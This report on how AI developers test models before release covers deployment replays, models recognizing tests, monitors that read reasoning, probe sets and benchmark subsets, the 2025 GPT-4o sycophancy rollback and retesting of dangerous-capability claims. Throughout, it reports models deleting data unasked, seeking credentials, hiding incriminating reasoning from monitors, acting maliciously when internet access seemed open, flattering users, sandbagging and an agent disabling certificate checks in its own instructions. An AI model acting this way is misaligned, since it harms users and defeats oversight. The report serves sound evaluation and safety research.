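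The GPT-5.6 card gives some evidence that agent replays can predict real changes. In the replays, GPT-5.6 Sol took actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking, more often than GPT-5.5 did. OpenAI saw increases of similar size when it monitored its employees' real use of the model. However, some of the replayed tasks came from an early version of GPT-5.6 Sol, so the prediction was not based only on the old model's traffic.

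OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the same kind of test on 54,218 internal coding tasks. Astra received 34 flags for such severe actions, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large. Despite this overall improvement, Astra searched for credentials more often than Sol.

### When a model can tell it is being tested

If a model behaves well only when it suspects it is being tested, it can pass tests and still behave badly with users. Williams and colleagues used three measures of how easily GPT-5.2 recognizes different tests. They gave a separate copy of the model each full transcript and asked whether it came from a test or from real use. They also had monitors read the original model's reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test (one that checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend) and, as a separate measure,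 for any thoughts about graders or oversight.

| Source of transcripts | Labeled a test when asked | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Reasoning about graders or oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.08% |
| Tests for deception and sabotage | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
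| SWE-Bench, a coding benchmark | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |
| AIME, a mathematics contest | 99.9% | 0% | 1.5% |

The first column shows only that the model could recognize a test when asked, mostly from obvious cues such as exam-style questions. The other two columns are more worrying because the model brought up testing without being asked. The monitors also judged that such thoughts influenced its decisions more often in alignment tests than in replays.

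A model can easily recognize a cheap sweep as a test, because the prompts are short and in a standard format. If an update makes the model better at spotting tests, its failure rate in the sweep could fall while its failure rate in real use stays the same. Comparing the new version with the baseline would not correct for this, because the two versions would differ in how well they recognize the sweep.

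Replays make models less likely to recognize that they are being tested, but don't eliminate the problem. In the 54,218 coding tasks, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested 9.6% of the time, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original runs, which came from several models. When OpenAI excluded the tasks where either model showed this awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags. This is somewhat reassuring, but the exclusion misses any awareness that didn't appear in the model's reasoning.

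Such awareness was more common in handwritten tests. Apollo Research, which also tested Astra, found it in 41 to 51% of samples, depending on reasoning effort, and concluded that the low rates of misbehavior it had seen were not substantial evidence either way. A comment on the forum version of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* suggests that tool errors and unexpectedly changed files prompt this awareness in both real and simulated use. If so, some of it may be a reaction to a strange situation rather than to a flaw in the test.

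### Graders and readable reasoning

Checking forecasts after release can't reveal a bad grader. The same grader scores both the replays and the real conversations, so if it misses half of all harassment in both, the forecast will still look accurate. OpenAI says its grader for fabricated facts is less precise than the others. The developer needs a separate check, such as having people grade some of the same replies.

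Several categories also depend on the model's written reasoning. A false statement counts as a fabricated fact only if the reasoning shows that the model knew it was false. If later models reason less openly, the measured rate will fall even if the behavior stays the same.

That may already affect the Astra results. OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than earlier models to put incriminating information in its reasoning, and the monitor that flagged the coding replays judged that reasoning. Some of the fall from 73 flags to 34 could therefore reflect a change in what Astra writes down. OpenAI's other tests suggest that a monitor can recognize highly destructive actions without seeing the reasoning, so the effect is probably larger for subtle deception than for deleted data.

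### Conversations missing from the record

For privacy, the ChatGPT study used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. OpenAI automatically removed account details and identifying information and published only totals. The sample also left out temporary chats, business accounts, companies that use the models through their own software, and conversations with attached files. People may well choose temporary chats for the most sensitive subjects, and the replays would then underrepresent those subjects.

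Old conversations can't show how people will use a new ability. In the GPT-5.4 study, differences between old and new traffic caused smaller errors than the simulated environment did, but Williams and colleagues warn against expecting this when a model gains major new abilities or tools. Usage also changes while a model is deployed. For the typical behavior, rates varied more from week to week within one model's deployment than between successive models, although changes to the system prompt may explain part of this. The researchers used traffic from a long period and now think the most recent weeks might have been better.

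### Failures too rare to appear

OpenAI says that its replays can't measure behaviors that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing even once in a million replays:

1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.095

By the rule of three, a 95% chance of seeing it would take about 30 million replays.

Williams and colleagues propose replaying more of the risky conversations and then correcting for having done so. They have not yet tested this. It is a form of importance sampling, like the method that Angell and colleagues used, but it changes the mix of prompts instead of altering the model. With n replays, the estimate is:

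failure rate = (w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ) / n

Here f is 1 if the replay fails and 0 otherwise. The weight w is this kind of conversation's share of real use divided by its share of the sample.

Suppose a type of failure happens once in 10 million conversations. A filter that takes little compute selects one conversation in 1,000, and this group contains 90% of the failures. The failure rate within the group is then about one in 11,000. If 500,000 of a million replays come from the group, they will contain about 45 failures. The group makes up 0.1% of real use but 50% of the sample, so each of these failures has a weight of 0.1 / 50, or 0.002. The estimated failure rate is 45 × 0.002 / 1,000,000, or 0.09 per million, close to the true rate of 0.1 per million.

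The developer would need to filter 500 million conversations to find that many risky ones. The result also depends on how good the filter is. The other half of the replays would almost certainly contain no failures, so the estimate would leave out the 10% of failures that the filter misses. If a failure did turn up in that half, it would have a weight of about 2 and push the estimate to roughly 20 times the true rate.

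Oversampling can't help with situations that are absent from past traffic. For the Astra system card, the UK's AI Security Institute put Astra in simulated cybersecurity challenges where earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions did not mention internet access, Astra took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. It often considered that the environment might be simulated, so it is unclear how it would act in a real one. Ordinary coding tasks would rarely create such a situation, so testers have to construct it.

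### Replays without private data

Outside testers and small companies can use WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its creators offered free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to people who agreed to share their chats. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations through each of the three newer models. The average error was 2.44×, compared with 1.75× for recent ChatGPT conversations. When they used the replays to predict which of two models would do better on a given behavior, they were right 63.9% of the time, which is better than chance but would be a poor basis for deciding whether an update had caused a regression.

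Sheahan and Carroll (2026) extended the test to five OpenAI models and 19 behaviors in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* 95% of the predictions were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. The replays reproduced calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at a rate similar to the real one, although the original conversations predate it by more than a year. But for the six behaviors most closely tied to agents, errors were about 37 times as large as for the rest. About two thirds of the conversations in the WildChat sample had at most two user messages, and 3% were only a greeting.

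Outsiders usually can't see a model's reasoning either. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error for misconduct only from 3.6× to 4.0×, but roughly tripled the error for concealed uncertainty.

Public conversations also allow comparisons between companies. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four developers and had GPT-5.4 judge whether each reply was misaligned in any way. For the 11 models that also had published results from Petri, Anthropic's automated auditor, the two methods agreed on the order of 53 out of 55 pairs. This is surprising because Petri tests for serious misconduct in invented scenarios, not everyday chats. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that everyday failures may predict serious ones, or that Petri's overall score may mostly reflect everyday failures, but they don't know which is right. They also acknowledge that an OpenAI judge might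 favor OpenAI's models. A second judge, o3, gave almost the same ranking, but it is also an OpenAI model.

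## Fixed probe sets for properties known to break

Replaying conversations can uncover a failure nobody had thought of. Once the developer knows about the failure, a much smaller test can check whether it has come back. Programmers write a test for each bug they fix in ordinary software and rerun all the tests after every change. A fixed probe set applies the same method to a language model. Every new version answers the same prompts, and each prompt comes with a rule for judging the response.

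### From a failure to a probe

In *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, Zhou (2026) proposes a procedure based on a literature review and experience with an assistant built into clinical-research software. In outline, the developer takes five steps.

1. Collect past failures and fragile properties, including those that red-teaming has exposed.
2. Write one or more prompts for each, with a pass criterion.
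3. Freeze the prompts and criteria, and save the current version's responses as a baseline.
4. Run the set whenever the model changes, and also after changes to the instructions around it or to the documents it searches.
5. Apply a rule, written in advance, for which results block a release.

The pass criterion should describe a constraint on the response, because two good responses rarely match word for word. These examples are invented:

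| Property | Probe | The version passes if |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | A request for working malware | It refuses |
| Willingness to help | A question about which cleaning products are dangerous to mix | It answers |
| Sycophancy | A user announces a plan to stop taking prescribed medicine and asks for encouragement | It disagrees and explains the risk |
| Honesty about tools | A search tool returns an error | It reports the error and invents no results |
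| Output format | A request for JSON with four named fields | A program can read the output and finds all four |
| Untouched content | A function with doctests to revise | All the doctests remain |

A program can check the last two at almost no cost. Zhou suggests a similar check for privacy: put fictitious patient names into the documents, ask questions that might lead the model to reveal them, and search the answers for those names. A person or another model has to grade sycophancy and honesty, so the grader's errors affect the result.

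Prompts collected from failures need to be rerun before they can serve as a baseline. Suppose a model fails each of 1,000 prompts 5% of the time. One run produces about 50 failures. If the developer saves those 50 prompts, the next version will pass about 47 or 48 of them even if the failure rate hasn't changed, and the fault will seem nearly fixed. To avoid this, the developer can run the saved prompts several more times on the current version and use the failure rates from those runs as the baseline.

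Like the hard prompts in OpenAI's replay study, a probe set built from past failures also represents ordinary use poorly. It can show that a known fault has returned, but not how often users will encounter it.

### A pilot with text classifiers

*Alteron* (Hossain, Chowdhury and Fuad, 2026) describes a tool that automates this kind of check for text classifiers, small models that assign each text a label, such as positive or negative. The tool uses metamorphic testing, which changes inputs in ways that have a known effect on the correct answer. Extra spaces or a typing error should leave the label unchanged, while a well-placed "not" should reverse it. The tester therefore doesn't have to label the changed texts by hand.

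Alteron generates the pairs of original and changed texts once, rejects invalid ones and freezes the rest. It also stores each version's answers. When a new version arrives, the tool keeps only the pairs whose original text both versions label correctly, then compares their pass rates, meaning how often each version also handles the changed text correctly. If the pass rate falls by more than a set threshold, it flags a regression. Some kinds of regression block the release, and others only produce a warning.

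The researchers tested ten kinds of change to the input text on four versions of a classifier, separated by three updates. The first update retrained the model, the second trained a smaller model to imitate it (distillation), and the third stored the weights at lower precision (quantization). Alteron flagged 16 of 81 comparisons, and 11 of those would have blocked a release. All 16 involved superficial changes such as spacing, capital letters and typing errors. Distillation caused the most flags, and quantization caused only one.

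The clearest case came from retraining, on a task where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another. Among the 7,513 examples that both the old and new versions got right, the share they still got right after extra spaces were added fell from 69% to 45%. A developer who looked only at accuracy on the original texts would have missed this drop, because that accuracy rose from 46% to 73%.

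That gap is too large to be chance, but the first version was not much better than guessing, which would be right about a third of the time because the task has three labels. Most updates to a working product are smaller than this one. The pilot also included only one update of each type and never compared two copies of a classifier retrained in the same way, so it gives no false-alarm rate. It shows that a frozen set can be run automatically and can find changes that don't appear in average accuracy. It is still unclear how well the method would work for long free-form answers.

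Alteron also replaces its baseline each time a version passes, so it could miss slow drift.

### Cutting a large set down

A probe set grows with every incident, and many public benchmarks have more than 10,000 questions. Researchers have tried to save money by finding a small subset that predicts the result on the full set.

Vivek, Ethayarajh and colleagues observed in *Anchor Points* (2023) that many questions are redundant. If past models that were confident of the right answer to one question were also confident on another, testing both adds little. The method groups questions on which past models' confidence in the right answer rose and fell together, then keeps the most central question of each group as an anchor point, weighted by the size of the group. In one example, 30 anchor points from a set of 872 questions correctly predicted 92% of a new model's answers to the rest.

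Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *tinyBenchmarks*, added item response theory, the statistics behind standardized exams such as the SAT. In its simplest form, the theory gives the probability of a correct answer as:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(β − αθ))

Here θ is the model's ability, β is the question's difficulty, and α is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. If α = 2 and β = 1, a model with an ability of 0 has a 27% chance of answering correctly, and one with an ability of 1 has a 73% chance. Polo and colleagues used several kinds of ability. They estimated α and β for each question from past models' results, grouped questions with similar values, and kept one from each group. They then estimated a new model's ability from its answers to those questions and predicted its results on the rest. With 100 questions in place of MMLU's 14,000, their estimates were within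 about two percentage points of the model's full score on average.

An average error of two points may be acceptable on a leaderboard, but it is as large as many of the regressions a developer wants to find. In *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025) measured how far apart two models must be for a small subset to rank them correctly at least 80% of the time. With ten questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, no selection method could reliably rank two models 3.5 points apart. For models two points apart, the best method was right at most 65% of the time. With 500 questions, several methods, including random selection, were right more than 90% of the time. Once a subset was large enough to separate similar models, often at about 250 questions, careful selection had little advantage over random selection.

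### One method, step by step

Ling, Zhong and colleagues (2026) explain in *Random Is Almost Enough?* why random subsets usually work but occasionally fail badly. Modern models resemble one another, so a subset that happens to be easy for one tends to be easy for all, and testing more models doesn't average this error away. The paper's method, BestRand, draws many random subsets, for example of 200 prompts each from a set of 10,000, and uses a few past models to pick a typical one.

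1. Draw a pool of 800 prompts at random and run five past models on all of them. That takes 4,000 responses, or about $1,200 at the 30 cents assumed earlier. Saved responses from earlier versions would cost nothing.
2. Calculate each past model's average score on the pool.
3. Draw 128 random subsets of 200 prompts from the pool, and calculate each past model's average on each subset. This needs no new responses.
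4. For each subset, take the difference between each past model's subset average and its pool average, square the differences and add them up. Keep the subset with the smallest total.

For brevity, suppose there are only three past models, which average 90%, 80% and 70% on the pool. If they average 91%, 80% and 69% on one subset, the squared differences from the pool averages add up to 0.01² + 0² + 0.01² = 0.0002. If they average 86%, 77% and 70% on another, the total is larger because that subset is harder than the pool: 0.04² + 0.03² + 0² = 0.0025. BestRand would keep the first subset.

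Ling and colleagues tested BestRand on 70 benchmarks. On the 44 text benchmarks, using a tenth of the questions, its average error was 2.67 points, compared with 3.17 for a single random draw and 3.26 for tinyBenchmarks. Their main experiments gave every method only five past models to learn from, which puts methods that need many at a disadvantage. According to *MINCE* (2026), tinyBenchmarks originally used about 296 past models, and a later method, MetaBench, used more than 5,000. With hundreds of past models, BestRand was about as good as the strongest alternatives.

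The gain should be smaller when a developer compares two versions of one model. BestRand mainly corrects for a subset that is too easy or too hard for every model, and most of that error cancels when both versions answer the same prompts. A plain random subset is then nearly as good and takes no preparation.

### Testing models unlike the old ones

All selection methods that learn from past models rely on the assumption that the next model will resemble them. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025) tested that assumption in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, using 11 methods on 19 benchmarks. Each method had full results for some models and estimated the scores of others from 50 questions. In one experiment, the researchers divided the models at random. In the other, the methods learned from the weaker half and estimated the scores of the top 30%, much as a developer does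 with a new frontier model. The table gives the average error in percentage points for five of the methods.

| Method | Similar models | Stronger models |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 50 random questions | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Random questions plus a formula fitted to past models | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Anchor points, weighted by group size | 4.9 | 5.6 |
| Item response theory, the full tinyBenchmarks method | 3.3 | 4.7 |
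| AIPW | 3.3 | 4.0 |

The fitted formula did well on familiar models but very badly on stronger ones, where only AIPW (augmented inverse propensity weighting) still beat the plain average. AIPW also predicts answers from past models' results, but it uses the tested questions to correct the prediction. Suppose a model scores 70% on 50 random questions, but was predicted to score 72% on them and 68% on the rest. The sample was probably about four points too easy, so AIPW lowers the estimate to about 66%. If the predictions are useless, this adjustment is close to zero on average, and the estimate is little worse than the plain average.

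Later results are mostly similar. When Ling and colleagues used older models to choose questions for newer ones, every method that learned from past results did worse than random sampling except BestRand, which uses those results only to choose among random subsets. *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (2026) tested two selection rules based on item response theory, and neither reliably beat random questions at reproducing the full ranking. By contrast, *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) reports that its learned method still outperformed the alternatives when a whole family of models was held out. But a new family is a milder challenge than a jump in ability, and neither experiment included an update that damaged one behavior without affecting the others.

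### Why a predictive prompt can miss a regression

Such updates are the main concern in regression testing, and prompts chosen for their predictive value are badly suited to finding them. An anchor point can stand for its group only because past models succeeded or failed on the whole group together, and training can change that pattern. In experiments by Qi and colleagues, fine-tuning on harmless data weakened refusals more for malware and fraud than for most other subjects. If all earlier versions had refused both malware requests and hateful ones, past results alone would have given no reason to keep a prompt for each.

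Prompts that every past version passed are the extreme case. Suppose a safety set has 10,000 prompts and all earlier versions passed 6,000 of them. Those 6,000 have identical past results, so clustering on past results alone puts them in one group with a single anchor point. If an update then breaks 500 of the 6,000, the anchor has about a one in 12 chance of being among them. The test would usually show no change, and if the anchor did fail, the estimated score would drop by 60 points when the true drop is 5. A random subset of 200 prompts would contain about ten of the broken ones and would almost never miss them all.

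Choosing the questions that best separate strong models from weak ones has a similar effect because, as Vivek and colleagues point out, it tends to discard very easy questions. A question that every model gets right doesn't help rank models on a leaderboard, but in a probe set it may reveal that an update has broken a property users rely on.

Vivek and colleagues warn that anchor points fail when a new model's answers don't follow the old pattern. Polo and colleagues give the example of a model specialized in one field, which many fine-tuning customers want. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of these methods, recommends returning to the full benchmark if a subset is unstable or less accurate than a random one.

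*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) predicts a model's scores on entire benchmarks from its results on others. These predictions could help a developer decide which benchmark to run first, but they can't reveal a regression that appears only on a benchmark the developer didn't run.

The safest way to keep a probe set small is to use fewer prompts per property rather than drop properties. If the set is still too large, the developer can run a random sample of each property's prompts.

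### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Fixed probe sets don't help with a property that has no probe. The best-documented example is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. It followed five other major updates and combined changes intended to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own.

One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings made this worse because people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. Memory of earlier conversations also increased sycophancy in some cases. Besides flattering users, the resulting model validated their doubts, fueled their anger, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

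The update went through the usual checks. Automated tests of mathematics, coding, conversation and personality generally looked good. In an A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new version and compares their reactions with everyone else's, users seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy.

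OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, and the company used its tests for deception and invented facts mainly to track progress. It therefore had to weigh good numbers against a few people's unease. It went with the numbers, and later called this the wrong decision.

The release began on Thursday, April 24, and reached all users the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see from user feedback and its own data that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt late that night to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

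The A/B test was weaker evidence than it seemed because it measured ratings, preferences between answers and patterns of use, and the new reward signal had trained the model partly on the same kind of ratings. The results were therefore likely to improve whether or not the answers had become better for the user. A test is most informative when it measures something that training did not directly reward.

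A suitable probe would have cost little. If the share of sycophantic answers had doubled from 10% to 20%, about 200 prompts per version would probably have revealed it. At 30 cents per prompt, that is $60 per version. The size of the change is unknown, but users noticed it within days, so it was probably not subtle.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to block releases over behavioral problems, such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality, even when A/B results were good. It also said it would give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes let volunteers try a model before release, and improve its automated and A/B tests. It would announce even subtle updates, along with their known limitations.

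OpenAI's later conduct is consistent with some of these promises. It now uses replays and automated auditors to check for unwanted behavior before a release, and it held back GPT-6.1 Astra because of a problem with the model's behavior rather than its ability. This doesn't show whether a version as sycophantic as the one from April 2025 would now fail a release test.

Sycophancy was a known danger in 2025. OpenAI had published rules for its models that discouraged it, its staff had discussed the risk for GPT-4o, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. But nobody had turned that concern into a test that ran before every release. A probe set covers only the failures that someone has written probes for, even if a policy or research plan names others.

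### How probe sets wear out

A frozen set also loses value with use. Zhou notes that static collections of adversarial prompts become stale as models and their uses change. Three other processes can make the model look better than it is.

Leakage occurs when the prompts, or close copies of them, get into the training data. Publishing the set makes this likely, because developers collect training text from the web. It can also happen inside a company, because the quickest way to fix a failed probe is to train on examples of the right response, and the easiest way to get those examples is to use the failed prompts. The next version then passes those prompts but may still fail when a user asks the same thing in different words.

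Rewording the probes is a simple check for this. If the model fails 1% of the original prompts and 5% of the reworded ones, about 280 of each are usually enough to detect the difference. Some rewordings are inherently harder, so the developer should also run both sets on the baseline to see whether the gap has grown.

A probe set also becomes less reliable when developers use it to choose between versions, even if no prompt reaches the training data. Suppose 20 candidate checkpoints all fail 5% of the time on some behavior, and each answers the same 400 probes. If the failures are independent, the best of the 20 will show a failure rate of about 3% by luck. A developer who releases that checkpoint and reports 3% has understated its failure rate by two fifths. Rerunning the same probes on that checkpoint corrects for luck in the responses, but the developer needs new prompts to find out whether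 it does well only on the original ones. A developer looking for the last checkpoint before misalignment appears will face this problem.

Repeated selection can also reward the wrong behavior. In the commentary *What does your benchmark actually measure?*, shash42 argues that a benchmark ends up measuring the simplest way to raise its score. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Roesner and Kohno in which an agent could revise its own instructions after working on a benchmark. Some of the tasks involved websites with self-signed security certificates, which software normally rejects because no trusted authority has confirmed them. The agent added a permanent instruction to skip the certificate check. Tests on ordinary tasks kept out of the process showed that later versions inherited the instruction and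 wrote insecure code, even after further rounds on a clean benchmark.

A probe set is saturated when every version passes nearly every probe. Saturation matters less for finding regressions than for ranking models, since a property that has always held can still break. But a set of very easy prompts must be much larger to detect the same drop in ability. Suppose an update triples the odds of failure on every prompt, which is roughly what item response theory would predict if a model's ability fell. A prompt that failed 0.1% of the time now fails 0.3% of the time, and one that failed 20% of the time now fails 43% of the time. Detecting this change with 80% probability would take about 7,800 of the easy prompts or about 60 of the hard ones. A useful set therefore contains some prompts that the current version sometimes fails.

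### Keeping the probes useful

Developers can slow this decline by reserving some of the prompts. They use the rest for everyday work and run the reserved prompts only on versions they are about to release, without training on them or using them to choose checkpoints. If failures decrease on the everyday prompts but stay the same on the reserved ones, leakage or selection probably explains the improvement. Splitting the set lowers sensitivity, because each part has fewer probes. A developer can usually detect a rise in the failure rate from 5% to about 10% with 400 probes, but with 200 the rate would have to reach about 13%. The reserved prompts also gradually become less useful, because each decision based on them reveals a little about what passes.

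Rotation replaces part of the set on a schedule. If a developer replaces 80 of 400 prompts with each release, consecutive versions are still tested on 320 of the same prompts, but after five releases none of the originals remain. The developer then can't use saved results to compare the first version directly with the sixth. They could add up the five changes measured between neighboring versions, but if each comparison has an independent error of one point, the total has an error of about 2.2 points.

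Running the baseline on the new prompts avoids this, and 80 responses cost only $24. But the old version must still be available, and a company that rents its model can't count on that. A reasonable compromise is to keep a small permanent core of prompts and change the rest. The core preserves a long record for a few important properties, and the changing prompts show whether good results on the core can still be trusted. Old prompts should leave the set because they have leaked or stopped being informative, not because a version keeps failing them.

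Independent tests give the most protection against a developer's habits. An outside group can write its own prompts, keep them private and report only the results. But its prompts and graders differ from the developer's, so a failure rate of 4% in one test and 6% in the other doesn't show whether the model has changed. The developer also can't easily repair a fault without seeing the prompts that exposed it, and once it has seen them, they are no longer independent. The prompts may not stay private anyway, because if the model runs on the developer's computers, the outside group has to send them there.

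Hands-on testing is even harder to compare between versions, because testers ask different things each time and their standards shift. But testers can notice a problem that no probe covers, as the GPT-4o testers nearly did. A developer can ask testers for the conversations that bothered them, run those prompts on both versions to see whether the difference is real, and add any that confirm a difference to the probe set.

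## Retesting catastrophic-risk claims first

Even a well-maintained probe set can be too large to run and review in full before every release, so developers must choose what to test first. The largest developers' safety policies prioritize claims that could lead to catastrophe if they turned out to be false. Many of these are inability claims, such as the claim that a model can't guide an untrained person through making a biological weapon. If an update gives the model that ability, the argument for releasing it no longer holds, even if all other test results are as good as before.

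### Why average savings are a poor guide

The cost formula uses the average harm of a missed regression, and rare disasters can account for most of that average. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If one missed regression in 10,000 led to $200 billion of damage, that alone would add $20 million to the average. In the invented cost example, this would be enough to justify full testing after every update.

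If the chance were one in a million, it would add only $200,000. The choice between full testing and a cheap sweep would therefore depend on a probability nobody can measure. A developer that counted only its own losses would also underweight such a disaster, because a company can't lose more than it owns.

OpenAI could restore an earlier GPT-4o in about a day, but withdrawing a model doesn't eliminate a pathogen that someone has already made with its help. This is why OpenAI reserves its closest tracking for capabilities whose harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy. The risk must also be plausible, measurable, severe, and new compared with what people could do with the tools of 2021. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists the reversibility of a deployment among the factors that affect when to test. A developer that publishes a model's weights can't recall them, so it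 has a stronger reason to test before release.

The list of catastrophic-risk claims is short enough to check often. OpenAI tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four capability thresholds, two for chemical and biological weapons, one for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and one for automated research. Suppose a developer checks such claims with 2,000 graded answers and 400 agent runs. At the earlier prices of 30 cents per answer and $1.84 per run, that costs about $1,300 per version, or $67,000 for 50 updates. A single full re-evaluation in the cost example costs $400,000.

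### How to retest an inability claim

An ordinary regression test checks for falling scores, but a claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability fails when a score rises. The people who trained the update may see that rise as a success. A model that is better at troubleshooting laboratory work is more useful to a biology student and also, potentially, to someone making a weapon. The test therefore needs an upper limit that the developer sets in advance.

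OpenAI's framework uses cheap automated tests, which it calls scalable evaluations, and expensive investigations, which it calls deep dives. In outline, the procedure works like this:

1. Define the danger. OpenAI's "High" level for biology is meaningful help for people with only basic technical training to create a known biological or chemical threat.
2. Choose proxies, meaning tasks that a computer can grade and that indicate whether the model is near that level. OpenAI's biological tests cover five stages, from the idea for a weapon to its release, and include questions about troubleshooting laboratory processes.
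3. Set an "indicative threshold" for each proxy, a score that suggests the model may have reached the danger level.
4. Test the new version at its strongest settings, with the best available supporting software and with its safety refusals almost entirely removed.
5. If the scores stay below the thresholds, the company's Safety Advisory Group can accept the inability claim without further tests. If they don't, the group can treat the model as dangerous or ask for a deep dive, such as expert red-teaming, a laboratory study or an outside assessment.

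Removing the refusals matters because a refusal hides what the model can do. For each new version, a developer may have to prepare a second copy that doesn't refuse, and the $1,300 estimate leaves out that work. Reusing the previous version's copy would be cheaper, but that copy wouldn't contain the update.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) announced this approach for models that improve more often, sometimes without a major new training run. The company also planned periodic in-depth evaluations to check that the automated tests are still accurate. Without them, a developer would discover an inaccurate test only if it raised an alarm, and would miss the most dangerous kind, which raises no alarm when the risk is real.

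### Setting the safety margin

The alarm has to go off before the model becomes dangerous. A reasonable threshold allows for chance, for better ways of using the model that people discover later, and for progress between tests:

alarm threshold = danger level − measurement error − later gains in use − growth before the next test

Suppose experts judge that a model becomes dangerous when it can answer about 80% of a large pool of proxy questions. The developer tests it on 200 of them, and chance could easily make the measured score 6 points too low. Better prompts and software might add 8 points after release. The developer tests only every fourth version, and the three untested updates could add 2 points each, or 6 in total. The alarm threshold should then be 80 − 6 − 8 − 6 = 60%.

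Testing every version before release removes the last item and raises the threshold to 66%. A model that scored 63% would need expert testing under the first schedule but not this one. Frequent cheap tests can save money on experts if the developer's estimates of the danger level and later gains are about right.

Those estimates are difficult to make. Anthropic's original policy called for a sixfold buffer in effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for improvements in algorithms. If a model passed the tests, a successor with six times as much effective compute was supposed to be safe too. Reviewing its first year under the policy, Anthropic (2026) reported that its tests in one domain were not designed to establish this buffer, and that its techniques couldn't predict one with confidence, so it had relied on observation and rough predictions. In October 2024, it replaced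 the fixed buffer with a requirement for informal estimates of how further scaling and research would affect the results.

### When a low score is misleading

A low score shows that the model failed under the conditions of the test. Someone who tries harder may get better results from it. Anthropic's review found that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. The company believed that the risk of having seriously underestimated its models was low. But repeated attempts alone can make a large difference. If a model solves a task 10% of the time, an attacker who can recognize a correct solution has a 65% chance of getting one in ten independent attempts.

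OpenAI treats the result of any one test as a lower bound on what a model can do. New tools can make an old result obsolete even if the model's weights haven't changed. A model that can't carry out a cyberattack in a chat window may be able to once the developer gives it a terminal and lets it run for hours. OpenAI's framework therefore covers significant changes in how people can use an existing model, such as allowing customers to fine-tune it.

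Once a proxy is saturated, every new version passes it and raises an alarm, so the developer has to pay for expert testing after each update or find a harder proxy. Anthropic faced a similar problem in February 2026. It concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective judgment than it would like. The company had already promised a sabotage risk report for every frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, and it published one for Opus 4.6.

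Passing a proxy test doesn't prove that a model is dangerous, either. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, access to mid-2025 models did not greatly improve novices' work. A model can answer a written question correctly without being able to get a beginner through weeks of practical work. Developers who treat every pass as proof of danger will restrict useful models. Passes are still worth considering, though, because developers have little other evidence between trials.

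It is harder to detect sandbagging, where a model performs worse in a test than it would in real use, possibly on purpose. OpenAI's answer is to find a test method that overcomes the sandbagging, or to assume a conservative upper bound based on results where the model did not sandbag. Both require someone to suspect sandbagging first. One warning sign would be a version that improves in general biology and programming while its score on the danger proxies falls from 55% to 45%. That version deserves expert testing even though its score is well below the threshold. Sandbagging would be much harder to notice if the model's score held steady while its real ability grew.

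### After a model crosses the threshold

The claim that a model is safe because it lacks a dangerous capability becomes less useful as models improve. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, OpenAI announced on September 3, 2026, that GPT-6 Astra had reached its "Critical" level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, the model could find new vulnerabilities and develop attacks on secure systems without step-by-step human help. OpenAI has to show that safeguards will prevent serious cyberattacks, because it can't argue that such a model is incapable of them.

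Its framework lists the kinds of claim a developer can make instead of claiming that the model is unable to cause catastrophic harm. For misuse, the developer might claim that users can't get around the model's refusals, that monitoring will stop them in time, or that only trustworthy people have access. For harm by the model itself, it might claim that the model reliably follows instructions, or that its software environment prevents dangerous actions.

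Updates affect some of these claims less than others. Checks on who may use a model are separate from its weights, so a new version usually leaves them intact. OpenAI expects to reuse many safeguards and says most deployments may need few new ones. Assuming that each update of a dangerous model is still dangerous can therefore cost less than testing whether it is.

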